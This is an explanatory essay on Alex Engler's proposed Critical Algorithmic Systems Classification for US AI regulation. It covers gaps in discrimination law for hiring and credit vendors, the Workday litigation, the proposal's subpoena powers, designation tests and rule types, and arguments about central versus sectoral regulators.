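# Alex Engler's comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation

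## Algorithms in decisions that federal agencies already regulate

The Critical Algorithmic Systems Classification (CASC) is a legal designation that Alex Engler proposed in August 2023 to regulate artificial intelligence in the United States. Engler, a former data scientist, was then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, the Washington think tank that published the proposal. He wanted Congress to give a list of existing federal agencies two new powers over the algorithms in their fields. The agencies could demand data, code and models from the companies that build and use these systems, and could write binding rules for the most consequential kinds. In *Proposing the CASC*, a short version published in Tech Policy Press on August 31, Engler (2023) called the approach "comprehensive and distributed" because one statute would cover many fields and divide the power among many agencies.

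Engler had in mind decisions such as whether a lender approves a mortgage, a landlord accepts a tenant, a college admits an applicant, or an insurer covers a treatment. In an interview for FedScoop's *A new idea for AI regulation would give more authority*, he said that people used to make these decisions and algorithms now make most of them. He calls the software an algorithmic decision-making system (ADS), meaning any computational process whose results serve as a basis for a decision or judgment. The term covers any technique, including a forty-year-old decision tree, a vision model that values a house from its condition, or a generative model if someone uses it to sort job applicants.

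The extent of the shift is less certain than the proposal suggests. The Brookings paper says that algorithms make or affect the majority of all decisions in these fields. Seven months earlier, in *Testimony of Alex C. Engler*, Engler had called the survey evidence on employment limited and hard to interpret, and had confined the claim to medium and large businesses. A June 2026 Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), mentions numerous surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring. These surveys show that the tools are widespread but show little about how many decisions the tools determine, because an employer counts as a user whether its software organizes a shortlist or rejects thousands of applications that no one has read.

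The laws that protect people in these decisions are much older. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, dates from 1964, the Fair Housing Act from 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act from 1974. Engler complains that they no longer fit neatly. On lending, the essay *Big Data and Discrimination* argues that many of the rules developed to challenge human discretion in setting prices, and that they offer little guidance when a firm sets terms using a statistical model with many factors.

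Existing law can still apply to algorithms, though. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the 1964 Act suits résumé-scoring software well enough, because the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Charlotte Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination. She relies on the doctrine of disparate impact, under which an employer can break the law without meaning to. A claimant shows that a neutral-looking practice screens out a protected group at a higher rate. The employer can answer that business needs justify the practice, but the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory way of meeting those needs. If Burrows is right, the substance of the old laws is fairly sound, and the problems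 are more with whom they bind and what an agency can demand to see. Most of the gaps Engler lists concern those two things.

### Where an agency's power comes from

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them by statute. The statute determines whom an agency oversees, what conduct it can act against and by what means. Its definitions therefore matter a great deal. If a statute applies only to "creditors", the agency cannot use it against a company that doesn't meet the definition, no matter how much the company influences who gets a loan.

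Many statutes let an agency fill in details through rulemaking. The agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and issues a final version that has the force of law, which affected companies can challenge in court. This process is slow; the Brookings paper cites a 2009 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, in which sixteen rulemakings took four years on average. Guidance is quicker to issue and explains how an agency interprets the law, but it isn't binding by itself. The EEOC relies heavily on guidance because Title VII lets the commission write only procedural regulations.

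An administrative subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony that an agency can issue without first going to court. If a company refuses, the agency can ask a judge to enforce it. Littler, an employment law firm, counted at least a dozen such enforcement actions by the EEOC in the fiscal year ending September 30, 2026, alongside about 97 lawsuits on the merits of discrimination claims. Engler's approach uses an existing power, which Congress had granted in more than 300 instances by 2012, according to his paper.

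Engler's scheme relies on ordinary rules rather than licensing. Under licensing, nobody may carry on an activity until a regulator gives permission, as with the sale of a new prescription drug. Under an ordinary rule, the product goes on sale without permission and the regulator steps in if it breaks the rule. A slow regulator therefore keeps products off the market under licensing but leaves them on sale under ordinary rules. Under Engler's scheme, a company could sell a résumé screener without permission, although an agency's rules might require the company to test it before anybody used it.

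### Vendors of hiring tools and credit scores

Employers mostly buy their screening software. Engler calls the company that builds and sells it the vendor, and the employer that uses it on applicants the deployer. The first gap he identifies is that the EEOC cannot directly enforce discrimination law against a vendor for developing and selling a discriminatory tool. A year earlier, in Brookings' *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities*, he had written that the commission's direct enforcement was limited to employers. Bloomberg Law's *Disability Bias Should Be Addressed in AI Rules, Advocates Say* reported a similar view among practitioners, that the employer is liable unless its contract with the vendor shares the liability.

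Title VII and its counterparts on age and disability bind employment agencies as well as employers, and they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. The central question in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether that language covers a software company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. The EEOC supported him on the legal question but not on the facts. Its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) offered three ways to bring a vendor under the statutes, which were to treat it as an employment agency, as an indirect employer, or as an employer's agent.

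In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because, on Mobley's account, they had given it their traditional function of rejecting or advancing candidates. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. Her best argument for agent liability was a hypothetical she had put to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college and sells it to employers who don't know this. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. Without agent liability, it seemed that nobody would be liable for the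 scheme.

*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) traces a limit of the theory through the later rulings. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. In May 2025, the court let the age claim go forward for a nationwide group but excluded applicants screened only on criteria that employers had chosen themselves. In June 2026, Claims Journal reported, Lin let most of the newer claims proceed, including one that the software treats gaps in a work history as a sign of disability. The EEOC's 2022 guidance had used almost exactly that example. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools look only at qualifications. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate, and it will hear the applicants' request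 for a full class action on March 9, 2027.

Engler's "cannot" was probably too strong when he wrote it, because the statutes already included the words "any agent", and it looks weaker now. A narrower gap remains, because agent liability covers what the software does on an employer's behalf, while Engler was talking about its development and sale. Agent liability also rests, so far, on one trial court's reading of a complaint, which other courts are free to reject.

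Meanwhile the commission has been moving away from disparate impact, the doctrine that most algorithmic claims need. In June 2026 the Justice Department called EEOC employment guidelines unconstitutional (Appel, 2026, *DOJ decision calls EEOC employment guidelines unconstitutional*). It objected that the guidelines effectively pushed employers to consider race in hiring and promotion, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. By October the White House was reviewing a proposal to rescind the commission's decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would not change the statute, and applicants like Mobley could still sue under it. But an EEOC case against a vendor on these grounds now seems unlikely, even if the law allows one.

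Credit scores raise the vendor problem under a different statute. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate, and *Algorithmic Fairness and Fair Lending Law* describes it as applying to any organization that extends credit. A company that sells scores does not extend credit, so the lender answers for the decision and the company whose model drove it is, as Engler puts it, "technically excluded". There is some room for argument here too, because the regulation that implements the Act counts anyone who regularly participates in a credit decision as a creditor. An agency might apply that definition to a vendor whose score nearly determines the decision, though this reading would be contested. The definition and the gap both appear to be the same in 2026 as they were in 2023.

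Engler took the credit example from Selbst and Barocas's *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which proposes a different remedy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair and deceptive business practices in general, and Selbst and Barocas argue that this power covers more kinds of company than discrimination law does. Using it would also require no new act of Congress, as The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) stresses in its summary of their article. If they are right, a score vendor not covered by the credit statute is still subject to other federal law, and the gap is smaller than Engler's account implies, although the FTC would still have to choose to use its power.

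### College prices

Higher education lacks a regulator that supervises its use of algorithms. In a 2021 Brookings paper, *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education*, Engler found that at least 700 institutions used algorithms, mostly from vendors, to manage enrollment. The software increasingly helps decide the size of each admitted student's scholarship, and so what the student pays.

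To set scholarship offers, a college first uses a model trained on past applicants to estimate how likely each admitted student is to enroll, based on grades, family finances, home address and the share of the college's emails the student opened. The college's staff or an optimization program then compares ways of dividing the scholarship money and picks the one predicted to bring in the most students or the most tuition. At one large public university, this raised the share of admitted out-of-state students who enrolled from 12.1% to 14.8% while giving out less aid. Engler worried that colleges would find the exact limit of what a student's family will pay, and that some of these students would later drop out in debt. He admitted that the data to confirm this was not public.

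A college that takes federal money already has to obey civil rights law, so a racially discriminatory scholarship formula is illegal today. But no agency is clearly responsible for checking these formulas. Engler would give that job to the Department of Education. In 2021 he suggested that it survey colleges and issue guidance; by 2023 he thought it could write binding rules. Such rules fit awkwardly with his broader proposal, because the new power he proposes would cover only processes that an agency already regulates, and it is far from obvious that the department has authority over what colleges charge.

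The gap appears to remain open, while colleges' use of algorithms keeps growing. Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, report that prediction algorithms wrongly forecast failure more often for Black and Hispanic students who go on to graduate. They focus more on student support than on pricing, but a scholarship model trained on similar records could plausibly make similar errors.

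### Access to code, models and data

To evaluate a screening tool, an agency needs the model, the data behind it and a record of its results for each person. According to the Brookings paper, several key agencies lack the subpoena power to review this material systematically, and many cannot require companies to keep it. The paper does not list the agencies that lack these powers. According to a footnote, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau may not need new subpoena power, and the Justice Department may already have enough.

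The EEOC is a good test because it has subpoena power, but under Title VII it can use that power only after a charge, a formal complaint of discrimination that usually comes from the person who suffered it. The commission then investigates, tries to negotiate a settlement and may sue if that fails. This process suits a worker who knows what her boss did much better than a rejected applicant, who may never learn that software was involved. Claims Journal gives that as one likely reason why so few people have sued. The commission can pursue a case, but it has no comparable power under Title VII to collect and examine every résumé screener on the market.

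The Workday case shows some of the obstacles outsiders face. In May 2026 the applicants asked for the applicant data of Workday's customers. As Strydom recounts, the court refused, and in July it confirmed that the data belongs to the employers and sits in separate accounts that Workday may not freely open. The court also held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests of one tool, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. An agency with the subpoena power Engler proposes would have a better chance than private litigants of getting the applicant data, since it could subpoena both vendors and deployers. Privilege would probably keep the bias tests from an agency too, so it would have to obtain the model and run its own tests, which would require staff with the skills to do so.

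### From single fields to a general power

Engler arrived at his general proposal by working on these fields, and for some years he mostly asked agencies to do more with the powers they had. The proposal's closest forerunner is Brookings' *The AI Bill of Rights makes uneven progress on algorithmic protections*, from November 2022. It reviews the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding statement of five principles, and argues that agencies would have to do the actual regulating, one application at a time.

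In the same article, Engler described how poorly those agencies responded when the White House budget office told them in December 2020 to document how their authority applied to AI. The departments of Education, Labor, and Housing and Urban Development were among those that sent nothing, and the Department of Energy replied that it had no information. Only Health and Human Services gave a meaningful answer, citing twelve statutes. Engler also warned that limited access to data could be a critical obstacle to evaluating corporate algorithms, and his subpoena proposal grew out of this concern.

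Engler made this argument to the EEOC at a public hearing on January 31, 2023, not long after a stay in Berlin and Brussels to work on the European Union's AI Act. He urged the commission, as far as its existing authority allowed, to look beyond hiring to pay, promotion and dismissal, to recruit data scientists and auditors, and to use its investigations to audit the software. By August, he was asking Congress to change that authority.

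The Senate was about to open its AI Insight Forums, meetings that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer hoped to use to prepare legislation, and Engler expected some offices to take his idea seriously. Much of the public argument that summer was instead about a proposed federal agency that would license the most powerful AI models.

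## How the Critical Algorithmic Systems Classification would work

Engler told FedScoop that AI hiring was the "classic example" of what his designation was for, so this section uses an imaginary hiring market to show the mechanism. In this market, twelve vendors sell résumé screeners to American employers, and each vendor's tool scores 60,000 applicants a year. The EEOC suspects that some of the tools discriminate and wants binding standards for them. (All numbers for this market, here and below, are invented.)

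Under the proposal, the commission would go through four stages. It would first document that résumé screeners affect hiring and might meet the legal criteria. It would then use subpoenas to study how vendors build the tools, how employers use them and what happens to applicants. If the findings satisfied the criteria, it would designate résumé screeners through rulemaking and write rules for them. After that, it would keep using subpoenas to check on the companies, take violators to court where necessary, and update the rules as the tools changed.

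### Systems, categories and agencies

The Brookings paper's full definition of an algorithmic decision-making system (ADS) covers any process whose results are "a basis or component" for a decision. Engler excludes passive computing infrastructure, such as web hosting, networking and cybersecurity, that does not influence the outcome. He took that exclusion from a 2022 bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The definition in a later Senate version, the U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), is very similar but omits the words "or component". Those words would help the EEOC if a vendor argued that a recruiter makes the final choice. A score that the recruiter reads alongside a cover letter is clearly a component of the decision, even if lawyers could dispute whether the score is a basis for the decision.

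This is an extremely broad definition. A spreadsheet that averages two interview scores would meet it, so the narrowing has to happen elsewhere.

An ADS category is any number of these systems that "largely play the same role in a process", regardless of their technique or developer. The agency decides what counts as the same role. Once the agency designates a category, Engler calls the whole category a "CASC system", a slightly confusing term because it sounds like a single product.

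A covered agency is one that the statute names. Engler's tentative list has fifteen entries:

- the EEOC, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Communications Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission;
- the departments of Labor (with its Occupational Safety and Health Administration), Education, Health and Human Services, Housing and Urban Development, Treasury, and Veterans Affairs;
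- the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the Federal Reserve Board and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

Engler expects disagreement over his list of agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, may have no authority over private companies' models. He left out the Consumer Product Safety Commission because it may have authority only over products, not over decisions about people. The list also omits the Federal Trade Commission.

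### Subpoenas without a complaint

Covered agencies could demand data, code, models and documentation, and interview people about how they developed or used a system. They could subpoena contractors as well as vendors and deployers. An agency could use the material to audit one product, review a whole category, prepare a designation or enforce its existing rules.

The EEOC's present power depends on a charge, though the charge doesn't always have to come from a victim. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Shell Oil Co* (1984) shows the limits most clearly. Eleanor Holmes Norton, then the EEOC's chair, had filed a charge herself, accusing a Shell refinery of discriminating against Black people and women. She relied on statistics from reports that Shell sent the commission each year. The Court enforced the subpoena that followed. It held that a commissioner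 who suspects a pattern of discrimination need not name victims or reveal the evidence, but should identify the groups, jobs, methods and period involved as far as possible. However, the commission may see only evidence relevant to the charge.

In the imaginary market, a commissioner acting today would need some reason to suspect each company and would have to fit each vendor into Title VII's definitions. Reports like Shell's wouldn't help much, because they show who works for an employer and very little about whom a screener turned away. Under Engler's proposal, the agency could issue a subpoena without any suspicion. It would have to show only that the system has a significant impact on a process within the agency's statutory authority.

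The agency would also have to notify the companies, protect any private data and avoid disclosing trade secrets or other intellectual property. Such conditions are fairly normal for administrative subpoenas. In a report to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice listed notice requirements, privacy statutes and review by a judge among the existing limits on them.

Protecting trade secrets could later complicate rulemaking, because an agency must give the public a meaningful chance to comment on its proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is hard to do if the case for a rule depends on confidential details of a company's model. The EEOC could probably address this by publishing aggregate results, such as the range of pass rates for women across the twelve tools.

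An agency could require vendors to store data, code and old models only after their category of system was designated, but the review that leads to designation comes earlier. Unless another law required these records, the commission would get only whatever the vendors happened to have kept.

### The three tests for designation

During the rulemaking, the agency would have to show that the category meets three criteria, which concern the risk of harm, the extent of impact and the agency's existing authority.

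To meet the risk criterion, a category must be able to threaten access to health care, equal opportunity or access to essential services. Health care access includes insurance, billing and approval of treatment. Equal opportunity covers education, housing, credit, employment and promotion, and essential services include banking, emergency help and social services. Résumé screeners easily meet this criterion. Because Engler writes that a category "can pose risks", the EEOC apparently wouldn't have to prove that any of the twelve tools had discriminated. He concedes that "risk of harms" needs a clearer definition.

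Film recommenders meet the definition of an ADS, and a popular one affects many millions of people, but they fail this test because nobody loses a job or a loan because of them. Engler names them, along with generative AI for fashion design, as too trivial for the designation.

The extent of impact can be shown by scale or by coverage. To qualify by scale, the systems in a category must together affect more than a specified number of US residents. Engler suggests "perhaps 500,000", though he acknowledges that no number is definitively correct. He considered using a cost-benefit analysis instead, which would let the threshold vary, but thought it might make the process more burdensome. The twelve vendors together screen 720,000 applicants, so the category meets the threshold and the rules apply to all twelve, even though none comes close to 500,000 alone.

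That result is fragile, partly because the test counts residents while the vendors count applicants, and one person may apply through several vendors' tools. If the average applicant appeared in the records of one and a half vendors, the 720,000 records would belong to 480,000 people and the category would fail the test. Engler also does not specify a period for the count, and the same tools might well pass if it covered two years. The boundaries of the category matter just as much. If six vendors' tools reject unqualified applicants and the other six rank the qualified ones, the commission might have two categories of 360,000 instead of one of 720,000. Vendors would have good reason to argue for this split, since neither category would pass.

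Coverage requires that the systems together affect more than 25% of a specific population, such as a protected class or the members of an occupation (Engler's example is teachers). Suppose a tool affects 60,000 of the 200,000 members of an occupation. That is 30%, so the tool's category passes even though 60,000 is far below the scale threshold. If the relevant population were instead everyone who seeks such work, say 300,000 people, the share would be 20% and the category would fail unless it qualified another way.

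As written, the coverage test has no minimum number of people, and a category seems to qualify by covering 25% of just one group. If résumé-screening tools screened more than a quarter of the country's nurses, the whole category would qualify, including tools never used on nurses. The 500,000 figure might therefore hardly matter for widely used software.

The remaining criterion is that systems in the category make determinations in, or affect, a process that Congress has already authorized the agency to regulate, such as hiring for the EEOC.

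### The exemption for small firms

Engler presents the extent test as an exemption for innovative small businesses. A start-up that invents a new kind of system begins with few users, so the system's category stays below the threshold while the company works out what safeguards are needed.

The exemption, however, applies to the category of system, regardless of the firm's size. If a thirteenth vendor entered the résumé-screening market after the designation, with 500 applicants in its first year, it would have to follow the same rules as the other twelve from the start, because the category has already qualified. Its best chance of avoiding them would be to persuade the EEOC that its product plays a different role in hiring. A large technology company that invents a new category gets the same exemption as a start-up, although it would probably lose it much sooner. A start-up whose new tool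 serves a tiny occupation could pass the coverage test with a few hundred users.

The thresholds also apply only to designation, so an agency could still subpoena a small firm in an undesignated category if the firm's system had a significant impact on a process the agency regulates. A firm with 500 applicants could reasonably argue that its system had no such impact.

### Eight kinds of rule

Designation would allow an agency to choose from eight kinds of rule. The right-hand column below gives invented examples for résumé screeners.

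| Kind of rule | What the agency could require | What the EEOC might write |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies tell people that they are using the system | Employers tell applicants that software will score them |
| Transparency and explainability | Companies explain how the system produced an individual result, and how it works in general | Rejected applicants receive the main reasons for a low score |
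| Correction of inaccurate data | People can see and correct the input data about them | An applicant fixes a job title that the software misread |
| Efficacy and robustness | The system meets numerical performance standards, with testing before and during use | Vendors show that scores predict performance on the job |
| Non-discrimination | The system neither discriminates nor leads to disparate impact on a protected class | Vendors compare pass rates by race, sex and other protected traits |
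| Data privacy | The system does not expose sensitive data | Vendors keep medical details in a résumé away from other customers |
| Human alternative | Deployers offer a process without the algorithm to people who reasonably justify the request | A recruiter reads a résumé that the software cannot parse |
| Storage | Developers and deployers keep data, code, models and documentation for a set period | Vendors keep every version of a model for four years |

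The agency would impose only those of the eight requirements that address the risks it had established. For example, if it found that screeners often misread résumés, it might set rules on correction and testing but not on privacy.

The non-discrimination rule could go further than current law. Title VII forbids only unjustified disparate impact, as Burrows points out, but Engler's wording contains no exception for practices that the job requires. He probably meant the ordinary legal doctrine, but a statute would have to make that clear. It would also have to specify which groups it protects, since these differ among civil rights laws.

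A strict version would meet strong resistance today. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* summarizes the department's June 2026 opinion, under which an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The person suing must prove that the practice directly caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with a less unequal result. The department would object to a rule that capped the difference in pass rates between groups, whether or not the scores predicted good work, because it believes such standards push employers to discriminate.

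If a company broke a rule, the agency could seek an injunction to stop the conduct, restitution for the people affected, or civil penalties.

Only one agency could hold these powers over a given category. Engler says agencies with overlapping responsibilities could collaborate, as six did in proposing quality standards for software that values homes, or could divide the work by written agreement. Even hiring, the standard example, needs such an agreement. Engler gave AI hiring to the EEOC in his interview with FedScoop, but assigned algorithms in employment to the Department of Labor in his short version for Tech Policy Press. Both agencies are on his list, and he offers no rule for deciding between them if they disagree.

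### The correction about "formal" rulemaking

The Brookings paper originally made designation subject to the "formal rulemaking requirements" of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how federal agencies make rules. The current version omits the word "formal", with a note that Engler did not intend the technical meaning of "formal rulemaking".

The word would have made a large difference because formal rulemaking resembles a trial, according to the Congressional Research Service. An official presides, the parties present evidence and may cross-examine witnesses, and whoever proposes the rule bears the burden of proof. Agencies rarely use it, and the Supreme Court requires it only where Congress has explicitly called for rulemaking "on the record". Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)* describes hearings about peanut butter that lasted almost four months and filled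 7,736 pages of transcript. If Congress had taken Engler's original wording literally, lawyers for all twelve vendors might have cross-examined the EEOC's data scientists.

Under the ordinary procedure, the commission would have to answer significant written comments and publish the final rule at least thirty days before it took effect. Repealing the rule would generally require the same steps, so a later administration could not normally drop a designation immediately.

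### Chatbots, medical devices, free models and government software

A recruiter who pastes résumés into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them is using an ADS. The employer, as the deployer, would clearly have to follow the rules, but it is less clear whether the company that made the chatbot would. Engler told FedScoop that he does not tackle the mere existence of large AI models, so a company that sells a general product without knowing how recruiters use it is probably outside the rules. A company that advertises its chatbot for recruitment looks much more like a vendor.

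The classification is meant to exclude medical devices, because the Food and Drug Administration already regulates them. Engler distinguishes health care from access to health care. Software that looks for a tumor in a scan counts as a medical device, while software that decides whether an insurer will pay for the scan could qualify for designation. He also says that his definition of an ADS normally limits the scheme to software and leaves out physical products such as cars. The definition does not clearly support this, since it covers "any computational process", including one inside a car, so a statute would need to exclude physical products explicitly.

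The scheme is less clear about commercial use of free software. In a footnote to the Brookings paper, Engler says that it should not cover systems that people release as open source or share without compensation, and that he wants to cover only commercial use. Suppose an employer downloads a free résumé screener and uses it on 60,000 applicants. A literal reading exempts the system itself, so the rules would not apply to the employer. Under Engler's stated purpose, however, they would apply because the employer's use is commercial. The second reading makes more sense, and would exempt only the people who gave the software away. Otherwise a vendor could avoid regulation by releasing its screener for free and charging employers for installation and support.

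Government systems would be exempt unless the government bought them from a private company. If a state agency's own programmers wrote software to decide who gets food assistance, no covered agency could regulate it under the designation, but the same software from a contractor could qualify. This leaves an odd gap, since the risk test includes social services, many of which governments provide. A public university that built its own admissions model might also be exempt, while a private college with an identical model would not be.

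### How far the scheme widens federal power

The designation would extend direct federal regulation to companies that, by Engler's account, the EEOC cannot reach today, even though he writes that it "does not intend to widen the scope of federal regulation". He is right that it wouldn't let the EEOC regulate mortgages or anyone regulate film recommendations. But the authority test applies to the process, regardless of who supplies the software. Since the EEOC already regulates hiring, companies that sell hiring software to employers would come under its rules. Engler counts this as an advantage, because a few vendors supply many employers and regulating them interferes least with the market.

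The classification would give the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) new power over employers too, because the agency can currently issue only procedural regulations under Title VII. The EEOC has wider rulemaking power under the laws on age, disability and genetic information, so a binding rule on screeners and disability might require less new authority than one on race or sex.

Congress deliberately limited the EEOC's subpoena power. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the two senators who managed the 1964 bill, who had stressed that the commission's investigative power was "significantly narrower" than the FTC's. When Congress revised the statute in 1972, it kept the requirement that subpoenas relate to a charge. The limit works poorly for software, but adopting Engler's plan would reverse Congress's earlier choice about how far the commission may look into private companies.

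College admissions are the hardest case for Engler's claim, because it is unclear whether they pass the authority test. The Department of Education could cite the civil rights law that already binds colleges. But if that is enough, the test excludes very little, because some discrimination law applies to most important decisions about people. A stricter test could require that the agency already supervise the process in detail. This would limit agencies to their existing work and would probably exclude college pricing. Congress could avoid the problem by naming admissions and pricing in the statute, but that would openly widen federal regulation.

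## The case for existing agencies and the objections to it

In the Brookings paper, Engler rejects two alternatives, in which Congress would give the powers he describes to one new AI regulator or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alone. He argues that algorithms differ too much between fields for one set of standards, and that nobody can separate the software's part in a decision from the human part. He adds that a central regulator would know too little about each field and would gradually take over the existing agencies' work.

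### One set of standards for many uses

Engler argues that algorithms vary too much in their technique, their data, the process around them and the harm they can do for a central process to sensibly set all the standards, though he allows that disclosure and non-discrimination might suit every system. For example, a home-valuation model might go wrong because few houses nearby have sold recently, and a résumé screener because the employer's past hiring was biased. As evidence, he cites federal proposals and guidance on hiring software, home valuation and clinical software, which he calls highly detailed. He also cites the European Union's difficulties in drafting its AI Act, which was still under negotiation when he wrote. In his view, both the AI Act and the Algorithmic Accountability Act cover many fields but leave sectoral agencies too little room to write rules for particular uses.

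The variety of uses is a good reason for varied rules, but it doesn't show who should write them. The FTC could write one rule for tenant screening and another for credit scores. The current version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which has been in a U.S. Senate committee since June 2025, would have the FTC require companies to assess the impact of their automated systems and of the decision processes that use them. Engler's list of eight kinds of rule is also the same for every field, which suggests that the rules would cover fairly similar subjects even if their details differed. So most of the case against a central regulator has to come from his other premises.

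### Two regulators for one decision

Engler told FedScoop that an AI regulator would mean "two different government bodies regulating the same process", depending on whether a person or an algorithm did the work. That could be awkward in the imaginary hiring market. Suppose one vendor's screener scores 100 men and 100 women. An employer with a high cut-off interviews 20 of the men and 12 of the women, so women pass at 60% of the men's rate. Another employer with a lower cut-off interviews 60 men and 54 women, which is 90% of the men's rate. The EEOC's traditional rule of thumb treats anything below 80% as evidence of a discriminatory effect. By that rule, the software looks discriminatory at the first employer but not the second, and a regulator that examined only the software couldn't tell which result to expect.

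American regulation divides some decisions this way. The Food and Drug Administration approves the device that reads a scan, while states license the doctor who acts on it, and Engler accepts leaving medical devices with the FDA. He could reply that the agency can test a device against a known answer, such as whether a tumor is present. For a résumé screener, the regulator also needs to test the employer's cut-off.

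A central regulator could avoid the split by taking over the whole process whenever an algorithm is involved, but this raises Engler's worry about workload. If he is right that algorithms already affect most of these decisions, the new body would start with most of the EEOC's hiring work and take on more every year, while the EEOC kept the shrinking share of decisions that people make unaided. Congress could address the imbalance by moving staff and money along with the work. But the new body would then have to learn employment law, mortgage lending, health insurance and the other fields on the list, and it is hard to see what the country would gain from the move.

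Engler also objects that a central regulator's powers would constantly overlap with those of the existing agencies. He tries to prevent overlap in his own scheme by giving each category of system to one agency exclusively. In *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), legal scholars mostly at Georgetown, criticize this kind of exclusive authority, which they call the "single cop on the beat" model. They argue that when only one agency can enforce a law, its decision not to do so can amount to immunity for the companies that break it. They would rather give several agencies overlapping powers and accept some duplication.

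Their main example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is on Engler's list and which they describe as "essentially dismantled" by the second Trump administration. If the bureau had designated credit scores under Engler's scheme before that happened, the rules would still exist, but no other agency could use the designation to enforce them. This seems to merit a change in the proposal, and a fairly easy one, since Congress could let a second agency enforce the rules without giving up the rest of Engler's approach.

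### Knowledge of the field and knowledge of the software

Existing agencies know the human side of the decisions they regulate, and Engler adds that they have stronger connections with the people and companies affected. They know much less about software. In 2020 the White House asked departments to explain their authority over AI, and most gave no useful answer. Engler concedes this weakness and says any plan for governing AI needs technical careers in government. The designation would not pay for them, so he suggests more funding, hiring programs and a central pool of experts to help the agencies.

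Other proposals give the central pool more power. Two months before Engler's paper appeared, computer scientists and lawyers from Boston University and the University of Chicago recommended a "meta-agency" in *Before the National Telecommunication and Information* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2023). It would write and enforce baseline rules on the safety and accountability of AI systems in general. It would also lend its experts to specialized agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration, so that each didn't need to build its own AI expertise. Those agencies would keep responsibility for their own fields.

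Engler's objections have little force against this version, because the meta-agency would not need to understand hiring as well as the EEOC does or take over its work. There would still be some duplication, since a vendor of résumé screeners would have to follow both the baseline rules and any the EEOC wrote. Whether that matters depends on the baseline. A general duty to document how a model works would rarely conflict with an employment rule, but a general standard of fairness easily could.

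Cohen and colleagues propose a lighter arrangement, in which a Digital Redesign Bureau would have no enforcement power. Its specialists would help agencies draft subpoenas and judge whether a company's proposed fix would work. A separate oversight board would have one office to monitor companies and another to prepare evidence for trial. The proposal resembles Engler's idea of shared expertise, and it would address the staffing problem without creating a second set of rules.

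### Slow rules and early harm

Engler admits that delay could seriously undermine his scheme. He cites a four-year average for rulemaking from the Government Accountability Office, but Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* that the time ranges from about one year to nearly fourteen. They blame accumulated procedural requirements, organized comment campaigns and comments that companies write mainly to prepare for a lawsuit. Because four years is also a full presidential term, an agency that began a rule on résumé screeners a year after an inauguration could easily finish it under a president who didn't want it.

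As one remedy, Engler suggests exempting the new subpoenas from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which generally requires White House clearance before an agency asks ten or more parties the same questions. Without the exemption, a review of all twelve vendors in the imaginary market could need that clearance. He also suggests that Congress require rules for a preset list of categories, or set criteria that would oblige an agency to act.

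Congress tried something similar after the financial crisis, with poor results. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered regulators to write hundreds of rules, many by fixed dates. The law firm Davis Polk tracked them, and its *Dodd-Frank Progress Report February 2013* (2013) counted 279 deadlines that had passed. Regulators had missed 176 of them, or 63%, and had not published a proposal for 65 of the overdue rules. Outsiders can use a missed deadline as grounds to sue an agency, but the agency still has no extra staff to write the rules.

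The Georgetown group's 2025 paper proposes changing the rulemaking procedure. Agencies would issue rules and update them periodically, and could leave some of the industry's objections for a later round. That might suit software, which changes faster than most things agencies regulate, but vendors would never quite know which standard they were building for.

Even a fast agency would usually act only after the harm had occurred, because a category of algorithms qualifies for regulation only once it affects enough people. To address this, Engler proposes adding a few rights that apply to all algorithms from the start, perhaps including disclosure, non-discrimination and honest advertising. People could sue to enforce these rights. A bill called the AI Civil Rights Act would do some of this. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, it would ban algorithmic discrimination in fields such as housing,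 employment and lending, and would require independently audited assessments before and after a company deploys an algorithm.

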